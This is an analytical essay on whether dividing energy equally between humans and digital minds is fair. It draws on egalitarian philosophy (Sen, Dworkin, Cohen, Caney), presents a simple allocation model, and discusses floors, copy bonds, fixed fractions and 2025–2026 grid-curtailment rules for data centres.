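The average human uses 2,400 watts, which could run 120 digital minds on hardware as efficient as the brain. Whether this makes the joule a biased unit depends on what we mean by neutral. A unit is neutral in measurement if a given amount of the resource measures the same whoever uses it. It is neutral about the good life if using it doesn't assume that some ways of living are better than others. A division is neutral in outcome if it favours nobody.

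The joule is a neutral unit of measurement. It is also fairly neutral between ideas of the good life, since the same kilowatt-hour can heat a chapel or power a games console. But a large energy allowance is worth less to people who mainly want space and quiet than to people who race cars.

Neither kind of neutrality guarantees a neutral outcome. Suppose a relief agency gives everyone two metres of cloth. A metre is the same length for everyone, and the agency has no opinion about what people should wear, but two metres would fully clothe a small child and not a tall man. Likewise, if a human and a digital mind as energy-efficient as a human brain get 20 watts each, the digital mind can live normally and the human starves.

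### The same goods and different lives

In his lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) criticized the philosopher John Rawls for comparing people by their "primary goods", such as rights, income and wealth, which any rational person is presumed to want. People turn the same goods into very different lives, because their needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in treating goods as advantage itself, when advantage depends on what the goods do for a person. Energy would be an obvious primary good in a society with digital minds, since everyone there would need it, but comparing humans and digital minds by how much energy they get is open to the same objection.

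Sen conceded that primary goods might be quite a good measure if people were basically very similar. This helps explain why the joule works tolerably well as a measure among humans. With the best technology, the energy needed for a decent life varies between countries by a factor of only about 1.4. Ignoring that difference leaves some people a little short, but ignoring a 120-fold difference in need can kill them.

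Sen also objected to measuring welfare. He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximizing the sum of utility would give the pleasure-wizard more income, so the disabled person would end up with less money and less enjoyment from each pound. Equalizing each person's total utility would help him only if he is unhappy. If he has a cheerful temperament, he loses his claim to extra help even though he still can't get about.

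Sen therefore proposed equalizing basic capabilities, including the ability to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, find clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. By this standard, 20 watts each is plainly unequal. But Sen's list describes human beings. A digital mind has no nutritional needs, so somebody would have to decide what belongs on its list, perhaps keeping its memories or running often enough to stay in touch with its friends. Sen accepted that the weight of each capability depends partly on a society's conventions, and no society has conventions for people who can be paused.

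### Is the need for food a taste or a handicap?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended equal resources in a two-part article in 1981. He imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up an uninhabited island by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells to bid. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of course notes on the article, explains his "envy test", by which shares are equal when nobody would trade their bundle of goods for anyone else's, regardless of how they feel about their neighbours. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explains that the point of the auction is to make what people pay reflect opportunity cost, meaning what others lose by not having the thing.

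Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that Dworkin misunderstood how auctions work and that Dworkin's auction has no conceptual connection with the envy test. This hardly matters if energy is the only thing being divided, because when everyone has the same number of joules, nobody can prefer another person's bundle, and the division passes the test without an auction.

But Dworkin also counted people's mental and physical powers as resources. These can't be transferred from one person to another, so he proposed an imaginary insurance market. In it, people know how common a handicap such as blindness is, but not whether they have it, and they decide how much of their equal share to spend on cover. Society then sets taxes and compensation to match the premiums and payouts that market would have produced. It pays nothing extra for expensive tastes. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000)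 gives Dworkin's summary that shares should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive".

If bodies count as part of the bundle, equal shares of joules can fail the envy test. A human who gets 20 watts but whose body needs 100 would have good reason to swap places, if that were possible, with a digital mind that gets 20 watts and needs only 20.

The need for food can count as a handicap when humans share resources with digital minds, even though every human has it and no human insurer would cover it. What counts as a handicap depends on who else is sharing the resources, and a normal human body would take an unusually large amount of energy to run compared with digital minds. The need for food is also not a taste, because a person who has lost all interest in eating still dies without food. Dworkin was willing to treat a craving as a handicap if the person wished to be rid of it.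 Most people are glad to have an appetite, so it doesn't meet that condition, but their claim to food doesn't depend on appetite.

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) argued, against Dworkin, that people should be compensated for disadvantages they couldn't avoid, including unlucky tastes, but not for those they chose. Some people feel the cold badly and need thick sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable as everyone else. Cohen argued that Dworkin has to treat this as an expensive taste and refuse to help. Cohen thought these people deserve help, but not Louis, a character of Dworkin's who trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs.

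By Cohen's standard, a human's need for food and shelter is bad luck, because nobody chooses to have a body that needs 100 watts. Much of a rich person's energy use is not bad luck, because it comes from things people choose, within limits, such as eating beef and flying abroad for holidays. The human claim to compensation is therefore much closer to the several hundred watts needed for a decent life than to the 8,570 watts the average American uses. A digital mind that asks for extra energy because it has decided to think 120 times as fast is in the same position as Louis, who chose to cultivate expensive tastes.

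Cohen also discusses Jude, a character who is content with less than other people need. After reading Hemingway, Jude wants to watch bullfights, which makes him more expensive to satisfy than before, though still cheaper than average. Cohen saw no injustice in giving Jude the money to travel to Spain, but thought it reasonable to expect him to accept somewhat less than the normal allowance. A digital mind that can live on 20 watts is an extreme version of Jude. Cohen's reasoning supports giving it less than an equal share of energy, but not cutting its share to 20 watts.

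Digital minds currently run on hardware that uses more energy than a human body, and they didn't choose their processors. Anyone who wants to compensate humans for their metabolism must be willing to compensate digital minds for inefficient chips too.

### Equal shares of carbon emissions

Philosophers have had a very similar argument about carbon. Many of them, along with many environmental activists, hold that everyone should have an equal right to emit greenhouse gases. Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, rejects this even though he is an egalitarian. He thinks that people's total packages of goods should be equal, and that somebody with fewer emission permits can be compensated with more of something else.

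One argument Caney considers for equal permits is that everybody has the same basic needs, but some people need more fuel to keep warm, more electricity for medical equipment or more transport because of a disability. Another is that the atmosphere belongs to everyone. Caney replies that the same could be true of seabed minerals, ocean fish, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum, so common ownership would justify equal shares of the combined value of all these resources, not of each one. Humans and digital minds would likewise have to divide land, water and chips as well as energy.

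Some goods seem to need their own rule. We wouldn't let a citizen have fewer votes in return for more money, because equal votes express equal status. Caney sees no such meaning in emission permits. With energy, a patient who has a dialysis machine at home uses more electricity than the neighbours do, and nobody concludes that the neighbours matter less. So a smaller energy allowance need not mark digital minds as second-class citizens, though someone might argue that it would.

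Caney's other main objection is that people want emission permits only for what the permits let them do. Suppose that *A* may emit one tonne of carbon dioxide and *B* only 0.75 tonnes, but the state improves *B*'s energy efficiency until *B* gets as much energy as *A*. Caney finds it very odd to call this unfair, since *B* has the same opportunities as *A*. Similarly, if a digital mind can do with 20 watts whatever a human can do with 2,400, the smaller allowance does not seem to wrong it.

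The parallel is imperfect because emissions have substitutes. A household with solar panels can do without most of its permits, but neither a human nor a digital mind can do without free energy. Energy is therefore better to divide than carbon, but the objection still applies. The political theorist Tim Hayward proposed equal shares of "ecological space", which includes all the natural resources and environmental services that people can use sustainably. Caney replies that two people with equal ecological space could still have unequal chances of a decent life, for example because one had worse health or less talent for using resources. A 120-fold difference in efficiency is the same kind of inequality, but much larger.

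Caney also accepts that goods can replace one another only up to a point. Below some level of food, health or sleep, a person can't enjoy anything else. A human with a small energy share might welcome extra land, but only if the share covers their food. Similarly, a digital mind has no use for land if it has no power to run on.

Perhaps the best reason for treating emissions separately from trade, poverty and development is that countries disagree so much about those issues that negotiators might never reach an agreement covering all of them. Humans and digital minds may find it even harder to agree about welfare, but they could at least measure energy in the same way. Caney answers that a narrow agenda can cause deadlock too, since Brazil, South Africa, India and China all opposed dividing emissions without regard to need. He suggests seeking agreement on a minimum that nobody may fall below.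 Humans would presumably be just as reluctant to sign a treaty that could reduce their share to less than the energy in their food.

Trade would complicate the comparison further. Caney observes that if people could sell all their permits, handing out permits would in effect be handing out money. A tradable energy share would similarly be an income paid in joules, and its value to a human or a digital mind would depend on prices.

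### How the rule determines who gains

Sen's pleasure-wizard gets more because he is efficient, and Dworkin's insurance is meant to help people whose bodies serve them badly. A small model shows when efficiency increases a party's share and when it reduces it. Let *s* be a party's share of energy and *c* its conversion rate, the benefit it gets from each joule, so that its total benefit is *cs*. Suppose that extra benefit matters less to those who already have a lot, and that its value is

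*(cs)^(1−γ)/(1−γ)*

The number *γ* (gamma) sets how quickly extra benefit loses importance as a party becomes better off. If one party is twice as well off as another, an extra unit of benefit to the better-off party counts 1/2^*γ* as much. That is the same amount if *γ* is 0, half as much if *γ* is 1, and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2. When *γ* is 1, the logarithm ln(*cs*) replaces the formula.

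We want to divide a fixed supply so that the total value is as large as possible. At the best division, moving one joule from any party to another gains nothing, so an extra joule must be worth the same to everyone. Differentiating the formula with respect to *s* gives the value of an extra joule, which we set equal to the same number *λ* for each party:

*c^(1−γ)·s^(−γ) = λ*

Solving for *s* shows that shares should be proportional to

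*c^((1−γ)/γ)*

If *γ* is below 1, the exponent is positive and efficient parties get more energy. If *γ* is above 1, the exponent is negative and inefficient parties get more. If *γ* is 1, the exponent is zero and everybody gets the same amount, because two effects cancel. A digital mind with *c* = 120 gets 120 times as much benefit from an extra joule as a human does, but it already has 120 times as much benefit, so each extra unit of benefit counts 1/120 as much.

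The table divides 2,420 watts between one human with *c* = 1 and one digital mind with *c* = 120. That is just enough to give the human 2,400 watts and the digital mind 20.

| *γ* | Human's share | Digital mind's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 2,420 watts |
| 0.5 | 20 watts | 2,400 watts |
| 0.8 | 560 watts | 1,860 watts |
| 1 | 1,210 watts | 1,210 watts |
| 1.5 | 2,010 watts | 410 watts |
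| 2 | 2,220 watts | 200 watts |
| Very large (equal benefit) | 2,400 watts | 20 watts |

The pleasure-wizard gets the larger share when *γ* is below 1. Sen noted that an inefficient person can sometimes gain more than an efficient one from an extra unit of income, which is what happens here when *γ* is above 1. The table also shows how much the split depends on the difference between the parties. For two humans whose needs differ by a factor of 1.4, setting *γ* at 2 would give 54% to one and 46% to the other. On 2026 hardware, where *c* is about 0.24, the same *γ* would give two-thirds of the energy to the digital mind.

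Dworkin's insurance market leads to the same shares. Suppose someone has an even chance of being the human or the digital mind and must split the energy between the two lives before she learns which she will be. If *γ* measures her aversion to risk, she will choose the division in the table. With *γ* at 1, she buys no insurance against being human. With *γ* at 0.5, she moves energy from the human life to the digital one, because the same energy achieves much more there. The insurance protects humans only if its buyers are cautious enough to have a *γ* above 1.

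Very large values of *γ* are open to Sen's objection that a rule which always puts the worst-off first ignores how much others lose. For example, going from *γ* = 2 to equal benefit gives the human 8% more energy and the digital mind 90% less.

The model is too smooth to describe survival. It treats 20 watts as a 120th of a human life, but a human on 20 watts would soon die. Neither the model nor energy measurements can determine *γ*, which depends partly on psychology and partly on how much priority we think the worse-off should have.

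The shares in the table would be the same if we measured in hours of subjective time instead of joules, because the calculation depends only on benefits. The unit matters when the rule is "equal shares". As in the month-for-a-year example, equal joules then give the digital mind far more subjective time, while equal subjective time gives the human far more energy. So the joule, like subjective time, introduces a bias only when a rule requires equal amounts of it.

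### How copying brings the bias back

With *γ* at 1, the conversion rate drops out of the formula, and a digital mind gains no energy by being efficient. But this holds only for a fixed number of minds. If there are *n* identical digital minds and one human, the human's fraction of the energy is

*1/(1 + n·c^((1−γ)/γ))*

When *γ* is 1, this is 1/(1 + *n*). With 120 copies, the human gets 1/121 of the supply, the same share as against a single digital mind at *γ* = 0.5. Efficiency still affects the human's share through *n*, because minds that need very little energy can exist in very large numbers.

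A higher *γ* only delays this. At *γ* = 2, it takes 11 digital minds to claim half of the energy. Even if the rule gives everyone equal benefit, it takes only 120. No value of *γ* protects the human's share if copying is free and every copy has a full claim.

We can't use the model to judge whether the copies are a good thing. At *γ* = 0.5, dividing a fixed supply of energy among four copies instead of one doubles the total value, so anyone who wanted the largest total would keep copying. At *γ* = 2, the formula gives every life a negative value, and each new copy lowers the total. Neither result is a good reason for or against copying, because adding the same constant to the value of every life would leave the best division among existing minds unchanged but could change whether creating another one raises or lowers the total. To judge copying, we need to know which lives are worth starting,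 and we can't learn that from the conversion rate.

### Can anyone know how much welfare a joule produces?

So far *c* has measured subjective time per joule. But an hour of bliss is better than an hour of boredom, so a full conversion rate would have to measure welfare per joule.

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, discussed what would happen if engineers designed hardware to produce as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible from each joule. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits him with the names hedonium and dolorium for matter arranged in these ways. By default, he expected the two to be equally efficient. In their later paper, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that human experience might mislead us about this. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating affects those chances as much per second, so evolution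 may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, a difference engineers would not have to preserve.

Knutsson (2017) replied that it is unclear what anyone would be counting. Suppose we compared the energy efficiency of fear and pride by measuring "fearons" and "pridons" per joule. We couldn't do this without knowing what one fearon is, and Knutsson thinks units of pleasure and pain are in much the same position. One proposal is to use the smallest difference a subject can notice as the unit. But a machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible could score very high without seeming to suffer or enjoy anything very much, which might strike us as cheating.

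Shulman had suggested looking at agents' choices and at how many neurons, or their equivalents, are involved. Knutsson answered that we can't count the neurons behind a unit of pleasure until we know what the unit is. He also pointed out that Shulman's comparison leaves out the difficulty of building the hardware.

Philosophers also disagree about how pleasure and pain compare, apart from any question about energy. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that they are opposite sides of a single dimension. In a reply to the evolutionary argument, the Center for Reducing Suffering describes views on which pleasure is just the absence of pain or need, so nothing positive could match the worst suffering.

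Even if Shulman is right that a machine could produce as much pleasure as pain from a joule, we would still need to know how its pleasure compares with a human's to divide energy fairly. The figure of 120 compares only the power that each needs, with an hour of digital experience counted as equal to an hour of human experience because nobody has a better estimate.

How much an error in our estimate of *c* matters depends on *γ*. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the ratio between the two shares will be wrong by a factor of 100 at *γ* = 0.5 and by a factor of 10 at *γ* = 2. At *γ* = 1, the error makes no difference to the ratio.

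An old argument in welfare economics also supports dividing things equally when we don't know who benefits most. If either party is equally likely to be the better converter, an extra joule has a higher expected value for whoever has fewer joules, so equal shares give the highest expected total for any *γ* above 0. This argument suits our ignorance about how pleasant a digital life is, but it doesn't work for everything, because we know that a human can't live on 20 watts.

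### Why equal joules might be fair anyway

Someone who favours equal joules can accept all of this and reply that shares are not meant to make lives equal. Rawls compared a person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans to one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He thought society owed both people the same means, and that each was responsible for what they wanted to do with those means. On this view, a human and a digital mind with the same number of joules have each received a fair share, even if one of them gets 120 times as much life from those joules.

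The argument is stronger because any joule one party uses is unavailable to everyone else. Giving everyone equal joules therefore means that everyone takes the same amount from the common supply. If a human gets 2,400 watts, others give up energy that could have supported 120 lives, and they may reasonably ask why one person should be allowed to take so much more than anyone else.

Equal joules also removes one way of cheating, because a mind's design has no effect on its share. If efficient minds got larger shares, a developer could obtain more energy by designing minds that are very easily pleased, and if inefficient minds did, by building wasteful ones. Equal joules also lets a mind keep whatever it gains by becoming more efficient. Under the equal-benefit rule, a digital mind would have little reason to move from a 20-watt chip to a 10-watt one, because it would get only 0.4% more subjective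 time and nearly all the energy it saved would go to the human.

These are good arguments as long as an equal share is enough to live on. Rawls's wine-lover can learn to like beans, but not to do without food. If a human and a digital mind have 1,210 watts each, the human can live decently even with the technology of 2020, and loses nothing when the digital mind uses its share to live 60 times as fast. If copying digital minds reduces everyone's share to 20 watts, the human's complaint is that she will starve, rather than that somebody else gets more out of the same energy.

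## Which rules would keep an energy measure from leaving humans short?

If 8.1 billion people shared today's energy supply of 2 × 10¹³ watts equally with a trillion digital minds, each would get about 20 watts and the humans would starve. The table shows four possible corrections applied to this case.

| Rule | Each human gets | Each digital mind gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 watts | 20 watts |
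| 500 watts for each human, then equal shares of the rest | 516 watts | 16 watts |
| Equal benefit, if 20 watts do as much for a digital mind as 2,400 do for a human | 1,220 watts | 10 watts |
| Equal shares for humans and 8.1 billion original digital minds, which divide theirs with their copies | 1,235 watts | 10 watts |
| 0.01% of the supply for humans | 0.25 watts | 20 watts |

### A floor set by need

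An energy floor gives each human enough for a decent life before anyone divides the rest. At 500 watts each, eight billion people need about 4 × 10¹² watts, a fifth of today's supply. With a trillion digital minds, the floor would take 4 watts from each, slowing their thinking by about a fifth. It also protects humans however many copies of digital minds there are. With ten trillion digital minds, each human would still have just over 500 watts, though each digital mind would have only 1.6 watts.

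The 500-watt figure assumes the best technology everywhere. With 2020 technology, some countries would have needed a floor of 1,110 watts per person, and giving everybody that much would take 45% of the supply.

A floor for humans alone is harder to justify. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings that function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, because the beings may have different interests at stake. Different interests can justify guaranteeing a human 500 watts and a digital mind 20, but not denying the digital mind any guarantee. Yet meeting both floors would take 2.4 × 10¹³ watts, a fifth more than is available. An equal percentage cut would leave each human with 416 watts and each digital mind with 17.

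A shortage does less harm to a digital mind, however, because it can slow down or stay stored on a drive until there is power. This is a good reason to meet the human floor first in a temporary shortage, but it doesn't justify leaving digital minds switched off forever. Unlimited copying would make the shortage permanent, so Bostrom and Shulman think that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction.

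### Weighting joules by what they achieve

We could also count joules differently for different minds. If a digital mind gets 120 times as much life from a joule as a human does, each of its joules could count as 120, and equal shares would mean equal weighted totals. With a trillion digital minds, humans and digital minds would each get about half of what they need to live at the comparison standard of 2,400 watts for a human and 20 watts for a digital mind.

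The factor of 120 is based on valuing digital and human hours equally. If officials decided that a digital hour was worth only half as much, digital minds would need more energy to reach the same benefit, and each human's share would fall from 1,220 watts to 810. If they decided it was worth twice as much, the human share would rise to 1,630 watts. The energy people had to heat their homes would then depend on a comparison of inner lives, which using a physical unit was supposed to avoid. Humans and digital minds would also have a reason to understate how much they enjoy life, since doing so could increase their share.

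Weighting also penalises efficiency, because a digital mind that moved to a better chip would lose the energy it saved. Officials could prevent this by basing every digital mind's weight on a standard chip, whatever chip it used. A mind that beat the standard would keep the gain, and anyone who built a mind that fell short would have to supply the extra energy. This would work better, but officials would then be using a list of standard needs instead of measuring welfare, and a floor based on the same list would leave less to argue about.

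### Charging copies to whoever makes them

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. They expect that societies would restrict this, because otherwise some people would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support and bankrupt the welfare system. Would-be parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or governments might issue a limited number of permits. People who could copy themselves might do so to win elections, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest they might have to share their voting power with their copies.

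The same approach works for energy. Suppose that 8.1 billion humans and 8.1 billion digital minds have 1,235 watts each. If a digital mind makes 122 copies, it has to share its 1,235 watts with them, which leaves about 10 watts each. Everyone else's share stays the same.

But the copies never agreed to this. If the maker produced a million of them, each would have about a thousandth of a watt, through no fault of its own. Shulman and Bostrom themselves propose that how a being came into existence should make no difference to its moral status. A bond is fairer because it stops the maker before any copy exists to be wronged. If makers had to pledge 20 watts to each new mind for as long as it lived, a maker with a share of 1,235 watts could create at most 60 copies while running itself and all of them at full speed.

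The rule also has to specify what happens to the 20 watts when a copy dies. If they go back to the maker, it can delete an old copy and use the power to run a newer version. Shulman and Bostrom worry about this kind of turnover, in which huge numbers of minds that could have had long lives would have very short ones. Returning the watts to the common supply would remove this incentive to delete old copies.

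Applying the rule only to digital minds would look like discrimination, but applying it to everyone would be hard on human families. A couple with three children would have to split their 2,470 watts five ways, leaving 494 watts each. A limit on the rate of reproduction would be easier to apply to both. If every human and digital mind could add one new claimant every 25 years, 8.1 billion digital minds would take about 170 years to reach a trillion. This limit would delay the dilution of shares but not prevent it, and it would still restrict large human families.

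Enforcement might be unpopular too. On an electricity meter, a digital mind that draws 20 watts looks the same as a light bulb, so hidden copies would be hard to find from outside. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It could search a computer, report whether it found a crime, and discard its memories of the search.

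### A small fixed fraction for humans

Another approach is to promise humans a small part of a very large total. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare should find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. By accepting the split, each side would give up a little and avoid the risk of losing nearly everything.

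About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Humans use about 0.01% of that much energy today, or 2 × 10¹³ watts, so they could live as they do now while digital minds used the other 99.99%.

However, nobody could safely capture all that sunlight. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that capturing 5 or 10% of it would be near the sustainable limit. A 0.01% share of that energy would give each person only about 120 to 250 watts, which is too little for a decent life. For a 0.01% share to provide 500 watts each, the total captured would have to be 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, a fifth of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

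The promise becomes generous only if digital minds expand into space. If they used all the energy that Shulman thinks the rest of the solar system offers, humanity's 0.01% would come to roughly 200 billion watts per person. Until then, humans would need either a guaranteed minimum or a larger fraction. Bostrom and Shulman later suggested a plausible, though weaker, case for giving existing humanity a significant fraction of all accessible resources, such as 10%. With 10% of the sunlight that could be sustainably harvested on Earth, each person would have at least 120,000 watts.

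A fixed fraction can also be less than an equal share. With a trillion digital minds, humans would make up 0.8% of all claimants, so equal shares would give them 80 times as much energy as the 0.01% rule. The rule gives humans more than an equal share only when there are more than 81 trillion digital minds, so humans who expected fewer would have good reason to insist on a larger fraction.

The digital minds would also have to keep the promise. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions happen as often as they have in the past, but on a digital timescale, a human would live through an implausible number of them. In a society that thinks a thousand times as fast as humans do, one revolution per subjective century would mean one about every five weeks of calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement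 and will design their successors to do the same.

Some people would object that engineering a mind to agree with you is a poor way to get its consent. Shulman and Bostrom take this objection seriously and compare such engineering to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions, which would be more controversial than teaching children those dispositions. But they see nothing strange about a majority supporting an expensive minority. Societies already do this for the elderly and the disabled, and Britain does it for the Royal Family.

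### Enough joules and nothing to eat

All four rules assume that a joule is useful wherever it arrives. A human who receives 500 watts of electricity on a satellite but has no food will still starve. On Earth, that electricity can run a tractor or a refrigerator, but it can't easily replace farmland. At 4,000 joules of sunlight per joule of food, growing one person's food under lamps would take 400,000 watts of light. An indoor farm could use much less light, since that rate includes cropland used for cotton and animal feed. But even a farm forty times as efficient would need 10,000 watts of light per person, 20 times the 500-watt floor.

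Counting the sunlight that falls on crops against humanity's fixed fraction causes a similar problem. The world's cropland receives about 1.6% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, 160 times humanity's 0.01%. That 0.01% could replace all of humanity's fuel and electricity, but it would cover the sunlight on less than a hundredth of the cropland.

A computer needs electricity, chips and a way to get rid of heat, all of which are possible in a desert or in orbit. 80,000 Hours points out that there is little need for chips to be on Earth, and that space has more solar energy and minerals. It might therefore be better to reserve energy of particular kinds and in particular places for humans than to guarantee them a number of joules. Humans could have first claim on cropland and fresh water. If digital minds gave up the sunlight that falls on cropland, they could still use the other 98% that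 reaches the Earth, within the limit set by heat.

That limit, about a million watts per person, needs its own reservation for humans. If digital minds used all of it, the planet would already be as hot as it could safely get, and a human who turned on a heater would make it hotter. Humans could have the first right to release heat on Earth, and digital minds that wanted more power could use it in space.

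Reserving farmland would only keep solar farms from replacing crops. Digital minds could still live in city data centres, just as humans can live in flats, so the rule wouldn't segregate them from us by sending them to the desert or into orbit. Segregation would be a particular concern if they work with us every day. Shulman and Bostrom note that we may have closer social ties to digital advisers and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the globe.

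Reserving land for humanity also doesn't ensure that any particular person eats. A landowner could lease the fields to a data centre and leave the neighbours hungry. The rules would need to give each person a right to food from the reserved land and limit what owners could sell. The reservation should end if people find a way to make food with much less land, since it would then keep energy from digital minds without helping anyone.

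### Whose power goes off first today

Grid operators already have to choose between households and data centres when power runs short. The best-known American law on this is the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025. If a large customer connects directly to the high-voltage grid after 2025, its utility must be able to cut its power during "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders blackouts to prevent a wider collapse. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.

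If a new site uses more than 75 megawatts and can generate at least half its own power, the law also lets the grid operator order it to switch to its generators or use less power once nearly all other emergency services available on the market are in use. Large customers can also volunteer to use less power in exchange for payment, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The law sorts customers by size, date of connection and type of business. This usually benefits households, although the law never mentions them or measures anyone's need. A household can keep its swimming pool heated while a data centre that stores medical records runs on diesel. The law therefore gives human needs a rough priority, which is easier to enforce than a detailed one.

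In July 2026 the Texas regulator applied the law to a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre next to a wind farm. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the data centre must disconnect completely within 30 minutes in an emergency and receives no payment for doing so. The developers had argued that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The regulator replied that they had voluntarily accepted this commercial risk in return for a faster connection.

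PJM, which runs the grid for a region between New Jersey and Illinois, tried to make the priority explicit. Data centres account for 30 of the 32 gigawatts by which demand is forecast to grow between 2024 and 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) covered new customers that use 50 megawatts or more and don't bring enough new generation to meet their own demand. In an emergency, utilities would have cut power to these customers before households or anyone else. This resembles the bond for copies, because whoever adds demand must supply the energy for it or go without in a shortage.

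Federal regulators rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October 2026, holding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). But the regulators had also told regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers, and the major operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and power stations together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own supply, and making costs clearer. The United States therefore has no single rule about whose power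 goes off first.

All these rules protect people from other people's machines. The data centre's owner is the customer, and the programs running inside have no claim of their own. At 10 kilowatts each, 7,500 digital minds would reach the 75-megawatt threshold in Texas, and the law would treat them the same as a bitcoin mine of that size. The regulator's answer about lost data would also no longer be good enough, because a developer can accept the risk of losing its own files but not the risk of death on behalf of the minds it runs.

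Cutting the data centre's power first could still be right even if those minds had claims. A digital mind whose memories were stored would lose a few hours of activity, while a family without heating in a Texas winter could freeze. But the 30 minutes before disconnection would have to be long enough to store the memories of every mind in the data centre.
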